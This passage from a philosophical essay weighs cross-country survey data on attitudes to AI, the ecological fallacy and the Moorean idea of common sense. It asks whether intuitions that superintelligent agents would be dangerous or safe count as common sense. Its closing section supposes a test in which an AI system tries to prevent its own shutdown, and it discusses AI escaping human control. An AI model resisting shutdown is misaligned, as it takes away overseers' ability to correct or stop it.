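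Online sampling could matter more. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. The World Values Survey, which reached many people who had never heard of AI, shows no simple relationship with wealth. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed its answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted the countries into three groups by their people's general values, leaving out attitudes to AI. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the shares who called AI good were:

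- 66 per cent in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco
- 61 per cent in ten mostly rich countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Sweden
- 57 per cent in ten mostly poorer countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Colombia and Pakistan

The poorer countries come both first and last. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites another comparison in which support for AI doesn't follow wealth. Support was highest in India (85 per cent), Singapore (83) and Taiwan (80), and lowest in France (43), the Czech Republic (53) and Poland (54). India is poor, while Singapore is richer than France.

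### Trusting the government to regulate AI

Perhaps people welcome AI where they expect someone competent to control it. In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI's figures, the share who did ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 81 per cent in Singapore, with an average of 54 per cent. Indonesia (76), Malaysia (73) and Thailand (70) were just below Singapore, and Japan (32) and Hungary (33) were just above the United States.

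The Guardian's article on the poll, *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025), said that the split over the "wonder and worry" of AI appeared to correlate with trust in governments. Across 28 countries, trust in the government to regulate AI does correlate with excitement about AI products, at about 0.7, but its correlation with nervousness is about zero. Singaporeans and Thais, for example, trust their governments but are still nervous, while the Japanese have little trust and little nervousness.

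With only 28 countries, chance could make the correlation between trust and nervousness look like zero even if the true figure were nearly 0.4 in either direction. Trust, excitement and nervousness were also all measured by whether people agreed with statements, so a general habit of agreeing would push up trust's correlations with both excitement and nervousness. Trust may therefore go with slightly less nervousness, and its correlation with excitement may be weaker than 0.7.

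Gillespie and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts how far an individual trusts AI systems from four factors. The strongest by far was a combination of believing that current safeguards are adequate and having confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI (a coefficient of 0.62). Expecting benefits came next (0.23), then knowing about AI (0.11). Concern about risks hardly mattered (−0.08). The first coefficient is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the safeguard statements was that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with AI, and agreeing with that is already close to trusting AI.

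After accounting for all these beliefs, the model estimates that living in an emerging economy makes almost no difference to whether people accept AI (at most 0.03). People in Brazil and Belgium who have the same confidence in safeguards, expect the same benefits and know as much about AI would accept it to nearly the same degree. That leaves little for a separate cultural effect to explain, although culture may have shaped people's confidence in safeguards.

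Confidence in a regulator can lower worry without changing the danger intuition at all. Imagine that a nurse in Singapore and a teacher in Ohio both see a 90 per cent chance that machines much smarter than people would do grave harm if nobody controlled them. The nurse thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the authorities will lose control, and the teacher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. The risk of grave harm from loss of control is then:

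nurse: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent

teacher: 0.90 × 0.50 = 45 per cent

The teacher should be far more worried than the nurse, although they agree completely about what such machines would be like. Most people think about aeroplanes the way the nurse thinks about these machines. They know what a crash would do to them, but they board because they trust the engineers and inspectors.

The polls are at least consistent with this. Malaysians and Indonesians have some of the highest trust in their governments to regulate AI, and they were the most likely to expect a rogue AI program to cause havoc in 2025. Across 14 of the countries in both polls, the correlation between the two answers is about 0.9. Much of that correlation must come from people who call everything likely. When the share who expected an asteroid strike is subtracted from the share who expected a rogue AI, the correlation with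 trust is about −0.3 across the 11 countries where the asteroid figure is available, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few countries. Neither result is good evidence that publics who trust their governments think runaway AI is impossible.

Distrust can also make AI attractive. Flanders and Nungsari distinguish a "stewardship" route, in which people welcome AI because they expect honest institutions to manage it, from a "substitution" route, in which they welcome it as a replacement for human officials they distrust. A shopkeeper who has to bribe a licensing clerk might prefer a machine. The World Values Survey can't show how common this is, because it had no question about whether people want AI to replace anyone. But in Flanders and Nungsari's predictions, which took other attitudes into account, people who had more confidence in their government than their compatriots did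 were sometimes *less* favourable to AI.

### The ecological fallacy

Most of these comparisons are between national averages, which don't by themselves show individuals' reasons. If people in poorer countries are more excited about AI, it doesn't follow that being poor makes a person more excited, because a pattern between groups can be the reverse of the pattern within every group. Statisticians call this mistaken inference the *ecological fallacy*.

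Take two imaginary countries with 100 people each:

| | Well-off people | Excited | Poor people | Excited | Excited overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richland | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) | 36% |
| Poorland | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 56 (70%) | 74% |

Suppose people in Poorland are, on average, twice as excited about AI as people in Richland, but in both countries the well-off are 20 points more excited than the poor. Something other than personal poverty must then be raising excitement in Poorland. It could be fast growth, a trusted government, a national tradition or hopeful news, and we can't tell which from the averages.

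Real data on AI show a similar pattern. In the Melbourne study, 69 per cent of people with high incomes trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of those with low incomes, although people in advanced economies trusted it less than people in emerging ones. Those income figures pool all 47 countries, so they could partly reflect where the high earners live. But Flanders and Nungsari compared people within the same country, and in the group of countries that includes the United States, Canada, Japan and Sweden, better-educated and better-off people were again more favourable to AI.

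Their strongest predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better. People who hold this belief tend to think AI is good for humanity, and it was among the leading predictors at least some of the time in all 24 countries. But the group of countries with the least faith in science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) was the most favourable to AI. This may be partly because many people there had never heard of AI and so were left out of the comparison. Within that group, faith in science also didn't clearly predict views of AI.

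National averages hide most of the disagreement. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, from secular cosmopolitans to religious traditionalists. Between 49 and 62 per cent of each type thought AI was good for humanity, and differences between the types accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation between individuals. Knowing a person's type therefore barely helps predict what they think of AI.

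### Does using AI make people like it?

People who use AI more tend to like it more, both within and between countries. In the Melbourne study, individuals who expected or had experienced benefits from AI used it more (correlations of about 0.4). More than 80 per cent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they used it regularly at work, and people in these countries were also among the most trusting. Stanford HAI notes that in data covering whole populations, use rises with national income, so the online samples probably exaggerate emerging economies' lead in AI use.

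Changes over time point the other way. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed the same 17 countries in late 2022 and late 2024. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, with the largest increases in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. But the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share worried about it rose from 49 to 62 per cent. South Korea was the only country where people became more excited about AI.

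This counts against the idea that people in sceptical countries will become more positive about AI as they get used to it. The correlation within countries between using AI and liking it could easily arise because people who like AI choose to use it. But this doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it less. A translator in Leeds may like AI more after using it every day, while the news makes everyone around her more anxious.

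The same surveys found that the share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 50 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2024. Ipsos asked about benefits and *drawbacks* instead, and found a rise over roughly the same years. Both series show more worry, but they cover different countries and use different wording, so it isn't clear whether hope has been growing too.

### What sets the English-speaking countries apart

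Income can't explain why people in English-speaking countries are more pessimistic about AI than people in Western Europe, since the two groups are similarly rich. Age can't explain it either, because young adults in English-speaking countries are also unusually negative.

Trust in government may explain some of the gap. Across the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Ireland, an average of 41 per cent of people trust their government to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent across eight Western European countries. But the two groups overlap a lot. Irish and German people are equally trusting (49 per cent), though Ireland has shared the nervousness of the other English-speaking countries and Germany hasn't. In the Melbourne study, about two in five Americans and Britons were willing to trust AI systems themselves, a slightly higher share than in France and Germany. English speakers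 seem more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about whether it gives useful answers.

A survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate suggests other possible explanations. Social Europe reports that 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons think AI already harms society, against 35 per cent in seven continental European countries. Britons and Americans also use chatbots less, with 37 per cent of Britons and 47 per cent of Americans using them every week, compared with 65 per cent of Spaniards. But Americans use them more than Britons do and are still slightly more negative about AI.

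Local harms from AI could be part of the explanation. About 63 per cent of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, at least twice the share in the European countries. Social Europe adds that the job losses people attribute to AI have not yet begun in continental Europe. These explanations are reasonable for the United States, but applying them to New Zealand would require further evidence.

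Politics and news seem to be more promising explanations. In the United States and Britain, majorities of progressive voters, up to 57 per cent, see AI as harmful, while similar voters in Spain, Poland and Hungary are mostly positive or neutral. In Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent of people are neutral or don't know what they think of AI's merits. Many continental Europeans may not have taken a side yet because AI hasn't become a political dispute in their countries. English-language news could spread the dispute between English-speaking countries, which might also explain why Australians and New Zealanders lost their optimism after 2021, but this is untested.

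### Separating culture from circumstance

Expected gains and trust in regulators are the best-supported explanations for why some countries are more hopeful about AI. They predict both individuals' attitudes and national averages. National wealth is a weaker explanation, and using AI may be more a result of liking it than a cause. None of these four factors explains much about nervousness or the expectation of a rogue AI. Culture could still influence expected gains and trust, for instance if a tradition of respect for officials makes people trust regulators.

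Studying migrants could help separate the effects of circumstances from those of culture. Researchers could ask the same questions of people in Jakarta, Indonesians who have moved to Toronto and people born in Toronto. If circumstances matter most, the migrants should come to answer like other Torontonians within a few years. If they keep the attitudes they grew up with, they should continue to answer like people in Jakarta, and their children might too. However, people who emigrate may already be more hopeful than those who stay, which would bias the comparison. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying applicants from Samoa, Tonga and some other Pacific countries to which New Zealand grants residence by ballot. Because the winners are drawn at random, researchers could compare them with the losers by interviewing both groups before the draw and again three years later.

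Researchers could test the effect of language by giving bilingual people in Montreal the questionnaire in French or English at random. The two groups would have the same incomes and government on average, so any difference in their answers would have to come from the wording or from what each language brings to mind. A rougher test of whether English-language news makes people gloomier about AI would compare people in Quebec who get their news mainly in English with similar people who get it mainly in French.

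To learn much about the danger intuition, researchers would also need to ask about it in the questionnaire. They could tell a random half of each group to suppose that a competent authority can shut down any AI system, then ask everyone how worried they are about AI and how dangerous machines much smarter than people would be if nobody could control them. If trust works as it does for the nurse in Singapore, the half told about the authority should be less worried than the other half but rate uncontrolled machines as equally dangerous.

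## Does the variation defeat an appeal to common sense?

Someone who wants to use the surveys against both intuitions at once could argue as follows:

1. A belief is a universal common-sense datum only if people of all cultures hold it, or would hold it once they understood it.
2. Cultures differ over whether AI is dangerous.
3. So neither the danger intuition nor the safety intuition is a universal common-sense datum.

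If this argument works, neither LeCun nor Soares can settle anything just by calling the other side's view ridiculous or crazy, as LeCun does with the fear of a takeover and Soares does with the pursuit of superintelligence. Both would have to rely on their reasons. The argument doesn't show that either intuition is false, since many truths aren't common sense.

The argument isn't quite valid. Under premise 1, a belief qualifies if people *would* hold it once they understood it, but premise 2 is only about what people think now. Suppose most people in one country take "AI" to mean robot vacuum cleaners, and most people in another take it to mean machines that could run an army. They will disagree about whether AI is dangerous, but they might agree if they had the same thing in mind. For the conclusion to follow, premise 2 has to be that cultures would still disagree after everyone understood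 the claim, which none of the surveys tested.

### Does a common-sense belief have to be universal?

Most philosophers who follow Moore think that a common-sense belief doesn't get its authority from agreement. Lemos, in *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*, defines a commonsense belief as one that almost everyone holds deeply, such as the belief that there are other people who think and feel. But he denies that anyone knows such things *because* almost everyone believes them. Similarly, people widely condemn many wrong acts, but their condemnation doesn't make the acts wrong. Lemos gives Moore's belief "this is a finger" the same weight as the beliefs everyone shares, though hardly anyone else ever held it, since it was about one finger on one occasion. He also says it is more reasonable for him to believe that he lives in Virginia and had coffee this morning than to believe any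 philosophical premise that conflicts with these beliefs.

In *Common Sense*, a review of Lemos's 2004 book on the subject, Greco says that Lemos takes the same view. On this view, the trouble with a theory that implies nobody knows there are other people is that it conflicts with "something known, something that also happens to be common sense".

A supporter of either intuition could therefore try to defend it without claiming that everyone shares it. She could say she knows that agents much smarter than us would be dangerous, just as Lemos knows about his coffee, even if people in other cultures disagree. But other people lack Lemos's belief because they weren't in his kitchen, and anyone who had been there would agree with him. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and Hinton and LeCun have much the same evidence about it, so neither can explain their disagreement by pointing to something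 only he has seen.

Philosophers dispute how much such a disagreement should worry Hinton or LeCun. Kelly, in *Online Papers*, reports David Christensen's view that they divide over a principle called Independence. Roughly, anyone who accepts it must judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Under this principle, Hinton couldn't discount LeCun's opinion because he thinks LeCun is wrong about AI. He would need another reason, such as evidence that LeCun had a worse record of forecasts. Philosophers who reject Independence can let Hinton treat his own arguments about AI as evidence against LeCun's reliability.

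Thomas Kelly's 2005 paper "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision", translated into French as *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, gives the fullest account of what makes a belief Moorean. Kelly starts from David Lewis's idea that a Moorean fact is something we "know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument" against it. He prefers to treat this as a matter of degree, rather than as creating a privileged class of beliefs exempt from the normal rules. On his view, people should never give up a belief in response to an argument if they know the belief better than they know at least one of the argument's premises. Moorean facts are known so well that no philosophical argument can give us reason to abandon them.

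Kelly also explains why holding on to such a belief needn't be stubborn. If you can't find a flaw in an argument, either there isn't one or you aren't clever or well informed enough to spot it. When the argument concludes that you don't know you have hands, the second explanation is much better, and accepting it is rather modest.

This scale doesn't measure popularity, so a belief that few people hold could in principle rank near the top. But neither intuition about AI is nearly as certain as Moore's belief that he has hands. And when someone can't find a flaw in an argument that AI will, or won't, escape control, it isn't obvious that a hidden flaw is more likely than a true conclusion, because specialists dispute the conclusion as well as the premises.

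The two intuitions are also more general than Moore's favourite examples. "This is a finger" is about a particular object in front of him, while both intuitions are about a class of machines, most of which nobody has built. In the same paper Kelly defends keeping a judgement about a particular case when it clashes with a general principle. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against this. Even if Kelly is right, his rule gives little help to people with either intuition, because neither intuition is about a particular case.

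There are two good reasons for premise 1 to require agreement, even though Moore and his followers seem never to have needed it. One is that agreement helps to tell knowledge from prejudice. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, accepts that much of what passes for common sense is local. People in some periods took for granted that the earth was flat, or that some races were more intelligent than others. He thinks there is nonetheless a "Hard Core" that doesn't vary, which includes the belief that many people have lived on the earth. It is reasonable to reject a theory because it conflicts with something you know, but dogmatic to reject it because it conflicts with a prejudice. But Kelly admits that a prejudice can feel just like knowledge to the person who has it.

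Someone in that position needs an outside check, and comparing cultures is one. The check is imperfect, since there must have been a time when people in only a few places knew that the earth was round. But if a belief that feels like plain knowledge in Boston seems far-fetched in Seoul, people in both cities have reason to examine where they got their views.

The other reason concerns the purpose of an appeal to common sense. Kelly distinguishes having evidence from being able to use it to persuade someone else. His family sometimes receives letters for a man called Frederick Jacobs, whom none of them has met. A passer-by who looked in the mailbox would have some reason to think that Jacobs lived there. Kelly knows that he doesn't, so he can dismiss the letters, even if he couldn't persuade the passer-by. Kelly rejects the view that something counts as evidence only if you could properly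 cite it to an opponent, because then anyone could deprive you of all your evidence by insisting, without argument, that nothing is evidence for anything.

So a person may be able to keep the intuition that AI is dangerous, and reason from it in private, after learning that half the world doesn't share it. But saying "anyone can see that this is crazy" implies that those who disagree have missed something obvious, and the claim is false if many sensible people don't see it. Premise 1 is therefore too strict as a condition for knowing something, but about right as a condition for telling others that it is common sense.

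Agreement would also give the appeal some force. Lemos points out that if almost everyone knows that other people think and feel, there must be a way of knowing it that doesn't depend on arguments only a few philosophers can follow. Similarly, if nearly everybody found the danger of smarter agents obvious, nobody could explain the judgement by saying that people had read Yudkowsky. Greco thinks philosophers should start from common-sense judgements partly because these are at least consistent and widely shared, whereas philosophical theories are inconsistent and parochial. An intuition about AI would lose that advantage if it turned out to be parochial.

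### Actual, near and reflective universality

Premise 1 still leaves open how much agreement is enough. People could mean at least three different things by calling a belief universal:

- *Actual universality*: every person in every culture holds it now.
- *Near universality*: in every culture, almost everyone who has an opinion on the matter holds it.
- *Reflective universality*: people in every culture would hold it once they understood it.

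A belief doesn't have to be held by literally everyone to count as common sense. If it did, no belief about AI could count, because many people have never heard of AI. Neither could the belief that there are other people, since newborn babies presumably don't have it.

Near universality is closer to what Lemos means by "almost everyone". It has no exact threshold, but some figures are clearly too low. In the British poll that came closest to testing the danger intuition, 70 per cent of people said that AI at least as intelligent as a human would be dangerous. That is too low, even though it would be a large majority in politics. If three in ten people didn't accept that other people have feelings, nobody would treat that belief as a common-sense datum.

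The agreement also has to hold within each culture, because a worldwide average can hide a large exception. Suppose that a country has 3 per cent of the world's population and only 20 per cent of its people hold a belief, while 98 per cent of people everywhere else do. The worldwide figure would be

0.03 × 20 + 0.97 × 98 ≈ 96 per cent

Anyone who saw only the average would think the matter settled, although in one country the belief would be distinctly odd.

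Reflective universality is the most promising standard for the danger intuition, and the easiest to abuse. It fits Reid's description of principles that people believe as soon as they understand them, and it allows for most people never having thought about agents much smarter than themselves. But suppose a woman in Osaka isn't worried. A believer in the danger can say that she hasn't really pictured such an agent. LeCun can say that a frightened man in Dallas doesn't understand how the technology works. If each side treats agreement with itself as the sign of understanding, both intuitions become universal by definition. That is absurd, because some people understand the question well and hold only one of them.

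Researchers could avoid this problem by testing understanding without mentioning danger. They could ask people in Osaka and Dallas to explain how a machine that out-thinks every human at everything would differ from a very fast search engine. Someone who couldn't see the rest of the questionnaire would mark the explanations, and the researchers would compare only the people who passed. If nearly all of them in both cities called such a machine dangerous, there would be good reason to consider the intuition reflectively universal. If those who passed still disagreed, premise 2 would be true in the form the argument needs.

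The researchers could explain only so much. If it took an hour of argument to persuade people, the belief would be the conclusion of an argument, and its supporters couldn't use it the way Moore used his belief that he had hands.

The safety intuition already does badly by this standard, because Hinton and LeCun understand the technology as well as anyone and disagree about it. It is less clear whether LeCun is also an exception to the danger intuition. He isn't afraid of machines more intelligent than people, but his remark that nobody would build one they knew to be unsafe suggests that he can imagine a dangerous one. He may think that smarter agents would be dangerous unless people designed them properly, and if so, his view is close to Russell's on this point.

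### What cultures disagree about

The larger problem is with premise 2, because "AI is dangerous" could mean (a) that today's AI does more harm than good, (b) that AI will probably escape human control, or (c) that agents much smarter than humans would be dangerous if people built them. There is less evidence of disagreement about (b) than about (a), and less still about (c).

People in different countries clearly disagree about (a), and response styles can't explain all of it. They also disagree somewhat about (b), but the countries rank differently, and much of the difference disappears after accounting for people who expect every kind of disaster. British pollsters have asked a question fairly close to (c), but nobody seems to have asked the same question in several countries.

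So someone who uses polls about (a) to establish premise 2 and then draws a conclusion about (c) has changed the subject. Similarly, the fact that cultures differ over whether a dog belongs in the house doesn't show that they differ over whether a hungry tiger would be dangerous.

For now, the variation does not defeat the appeal to common sense, because no poll has found a country where most people think that agents much smarter than humans would be harmless.

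A lack of evidence that cultures disagree doesn't show that people everywhere share the intuition that smarter agents would be dangerous. Someone who tells an audience in Jakarta that "we all know" this is making a claim about what people there think, and so far has no good evidence for it.

The questions about rogue AI give a rough minimum for how many people think some AI would be dangerous, since anyone who expects a rogue program to cause havoc next year presumably thinks so. Even on the most cautious reading of the Ipsos figures, about half of the Malaysians who don't simply agree with everything expect such havoc. The figures give no maximum, because people who expect no havoc next year may still find the idea of smarter machines alarming.

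Polls are more direct evidence about the safety intuition. The intuition is about AI in the actual world, so people who think AI is likely to escape control or destroy humanity don't share it. In a 2025 YouGov poll, more than half of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and few people in any of the nine countries Deltapoll surveyed objected to making the risk of extinction a global priority.

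The American figure alone is enough to show that the safety intuition isn't common sense. If half the people in every country held it, there would be no cultural variation, but it still wouldn't count as common sense. Nor does variation always defeat an appeal to common sense. If 92 per cent of people held a belief in one country and 99 per cent in another, the countries would differ, but both figures might be high enough. The argument should be about the lowest level of agreement in any culture. The safety intuition clearly fails that test, and the danger intuition is untested almost everywhere.

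### A precedent from the study of knowledge

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with an intuition about knowledge. Many used to think that knowing something is the same as having a justified true belief. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier produced stories in which someone seems to have a justified true belief without having knowledge. In a later story of this kind, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home, and a hospital tells him by phone that it has admitted a Mary Jones. The patient is another woman of the same name, but by coincidence his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul believes, correctly and with good reason, that his wife is in hospital, but most philosophers find it obvious that he doesn't *know* it.

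In 2001 the experimental philosophers Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that most students with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds disagreed, saying that the person in such a story does know. This looked like a problem for philosophers who treat their own reactions as evidence of what knowledge is. But each Asian group had only 23 students, as *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) points out, and the questions were in English.

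Machery and colleagues asked people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. When asked whether Paul knows, nearly two thirds of the Bengali speakers in India said yes, unlike the other groups. The researchers then asked everyone to choose whether Paul knows or feels as if he knows but doesn't actually know, and the four groups' answers didn't differ significantly. The researchers suspect that the usual Bengali verb for "know", *jáná*, doesn't always separate knowing from believing, and that the simple question therefore missed a distinction that Bengali speakers also make.

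The parallel with AI polls is fairly close. Asking people whether AI products make them excited is an even cruder test of what they think about superhuman agents, and a difference in the answers could likewise disappear if pollsters asked a better question.

The precedent gives only limited reassurance. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues extended the work to 2,230 people at 24 sites, speaking 17 languages, and conceded that their earlier suggestion of a universal core may have been premature. Answers to the simple question still varied. The odds that a person would deny Paul knowledge were about four and a half times as high in Brazil as in France, after adjusting for age, personality and other factors. They were also about twice as high among people who solved three out of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers as among those who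 solved none, so some of the variation has to do with how carefully people think rather than where they live.

Many experimental philosophers now believe that the intuition may be universal for at least some stories of this type. They reached this view by asking thousands of people, which nobody has done for the danger intuition. They also used a lower standard than an appeal to common sense requires. In the four-country study, the share who chose "doesn't actually know" ranged from 65 to 95 per cent across groups and stories. A majority in each group shows that an intuition isn't peculiar to one culture, but it doesn't justify treating everyone who lacks it as confused.

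There is also less reason to expect agreement about AI than about what counts as knowledge. People everywhere judge many times a day whether somebody knows something or is only guessing, but they have had no practice with agents much smarter than humans.

### Explaining the other side away

People on either side can say that the other side's view has a cause unrelated to whether it is true. A sceptic can say that Hollywood taught Westerners to fear machines. Someone who believes in the danger can reply that rapid growth and government enthusiasm have made people in China hopeful. On this reasoning, if a group's opinions come only from films or slogans, we can leave that group out when we ask what sensible people find obvious.

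An explanation like this has some force if people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Scriptwriters need villains, so they would have written about killer robots even if real ones were bound to be harmless. If a man in Dallas fears AI only because he saw *The Terminator* as a child, his fear is not evidence about AI. But a government that wants investment will praise AI whether or not it is safe, and a welder in Shenzhen whose wages have tripled will feel good about new technology whether or not a much smarter machine would be dangerous. Each explanation weakens the evidence on one side, so anyone who accepts only the one that suits them has corrected for only one bias. Motives closer to the debate also weaken the evidence on both sides, since an investor in AI has an interest in finding it harmless and a charity that raises money to prevent extinction has an interest in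 finding it deadly.

The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. A girl who learned from *Jaws* that sharks sometimes bite people is right, even though the film gets a great deal wrong about sharks. Many smokers first heard from a government that cigarettes cause cancer. Successfully explaining why people hold a belief removes only the support it gets from the fact that they hold it. Even if Russell's fear of smarter machines came entirely from the science fiction he read as a boy, his argument about machines that achieve the wrong objective would be just as good or bad.

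The explanation also has to be correct, and both sides tend to claim more than their evidence supports. There is little evidence that films, economic growth or trust in government shape what people expect of runaway AI. A good explanation of why Indonesians like chatbots may not explain their views about superhuman agents.

Films could even improve people's judgement in some cases. To have an opinion about an agent with its own aims, a person has to be able to imagine one, and *The Terminator* may be what lets a plumber in Leeds do so, as a thought experiment would. One way to check whether the film helped him understand the question is to change the film's details. If he fears a metal skeleton with a gun but not a brilliant program in a data centre, he has probably learned to fear a monster. If he fears both, and says that the program could outwit anyone who tried to stop it, his fear no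 longer depends on the film.

### How much evidence survives: an illustrative calculation

Culture probably explains some, but not all, of what people say about AI. The numbers below illustrate how much their reports would then count as evidence. They are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose first that people have an intuition that tends to track the truth. If much smarter agents really would be dangerous, a person reports danger with probability 0.8. If they wouldn't be, she reports danger with probability 0.2. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a report supports one possibility over the other, is

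0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should move from 50 to 80 per cent after hearing one such report.

Now suppose that half of all reports merely echo the person's culture, and that in her culture people who echo say "danger" 60 per cent of the time, whatever the facts are. Then

P(reports danger | danger is real) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

P(reports danger | danger is not real) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40

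and the ratio falls to 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. In a more hopeful culture, where people who echo say "danger" only 20 per cent of the time, the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.20, and the ratio is 2.5. The same method works for reports of safety. In the first culture the chance of a report of safety is 0.60 if there is no danger and 0.30 if there is, which gives a ratio of 2 in favour of safety. In the second it is 0.80 against 0.50, which gives 1.6.

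| Illustrative figures | How far a report of danger favours danger | How far a report of safety favours safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody echoes | 4 | 4 |
| Half echo a culture that says "danger" 60% of the time | 1.75 | 2 |
| Half echo a culture that says "danger" 20% of the time | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Culture weakens every report as evidence, but a report has no value (a likelihood ratio of 1) only if everyone echoes their culture. If you start at 50 per cent, a report of danger raises your probability that AI is dangerous to 64 per cent in the fearful culture and 71 per cent in the hopeful one, compared with 80 per cent if nobody echoed.

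A report counts for more when it goes against the local culture, because culture is then a less likely explanation for it. A worried woman in a hopeful country is less likely to be repeating what she has heard than a worried woman in a fearful one. The same is true of a man who finds AI harmless although everyone around him is afraid of it. On these numbers, people who want to support the danger intuition would do better to find people who share it in hopeful countries than to count more of them in California.

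The gap between the cultures, on the other hand, is no evidence either way. If the danger is real, 70 per cent of people in the fearful culture and 50 per cent in the hopeful one will report it. If it isn't, the figures are 40 and 20 per cent. Either way the gap is 20 points, and all of it comes from echoing. What carries information is the level of the answers, and you can read the level only if you know how strong the echo is. Suppose 50 per cent of people in some country report danger. That is what you would expect if the danger were real and the culture said "danger" 20 per cent of the time. You would also expect it if there were no danger and the culture said "danger" 80 per cent of the time:

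0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50

Even a perfect poll of people's intuitions about the danger couldn't show whether smarter agents would be dangerous unless someone had separately measured how much culture influences those intuitions.

Reports from different cultures are stronger evidence than reports from one culture when the strength of a culture's influence is unknown. Kelly makes the general point with emeralds. A sample of green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green" much better if the stones come from many places than if they all come from one mine. Suppose you can't tell whether a culture is the fearful kind or the hopeful kind, and think each equally likely. Ten reports of danger from ten separate cultures have a combined ratio of 2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1,024. Ten from a single culture have a ratio of only about 278, because that culture might be a fearful one. Both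 ratios are far too high for real life, since they assume that each person decides independently whether to echo their culture. Ten reports from compatriots who have all watched the same news are much weaker evidence.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are the weakest part of the example. They assume that people have some ability to judge agents they have never met, and nobody knows whether they have it. If people in every country said "danger" 80 per cent of the time whether or not there was any danger, agreement would be very high and the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. This is Reid's worry that a universal prejudice could produce universal consent. A supporter of the danger intuition can reply that people have experience of cleverer humans, which may carry over. A sceptic will answer that human rivals want food, status and territory for evolutionary reasons that don't apply to machines.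 Counting the people who share the intuition won't resolve that dispute.

### When evidence overrides a shared intuition

Even if researchers found the same intuition almost everywhere, its supporters couldn't use it to dismiss every argument against it, because the Moorean shift works best against philosophical arguments. On the usual view, as Kelly describes it, philosophical argument can't overturn Moorean beliefs, but experience or scientific discovery might. Lemos quotes the philosopher A. C. Ewing's complaint that if scientists had deferred to what everybody already thought, people would still believe that the earth is flat and the sun goes round it. Lemos replies that any theory, scientific or philosophical, is mistaken if it denies something we know, but he allows that some commonsense beliefs are false.

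According to Kelly, science has much more power here than philosophy because a scientist whose theory seems absurd can use it to make a surprising prediction that others can check. If the prediction comes true, even people who dismissed the theory have to take it seriously. A philosopher who thinks there are no chairs can't do this, because his theory would get no support even if we woke up tomorrow without enough places to sit.

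Some premises in arguments about AI, such as what it would mean for a machine to have goals, are philosophical, but others have consequences that people can observe. Suppose someone gives the danger a 1 per cent chance. Those who fear AI predict that a new system will try to prevent its own shutdown in a certain test, and she thinks this has a 90 per cent chance of happening if they are right and a 5 per cent chance if they are wrong. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so her odds go from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 per cent. A second successful prediction of the same strength, in an independent test, would raise that to about 77 per cent.

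These numbers are invented too, but they show how quickly observation can outweigh an intuition, even one that the whole world shares. If she kept her estimate at 1 per cent because everyone thinks AI is harmless, she would be ignoring evidence that she had agreed in advance should change her mind. Someone with the danger intuition would also have to lower their estimate if much smarter machines existed and people kept switching them off without trouble. Good behaviour by weaker machines would be weaker evidence, since the intuition is about agents that can outwit us, and a machine that can't has little to gain by trying.
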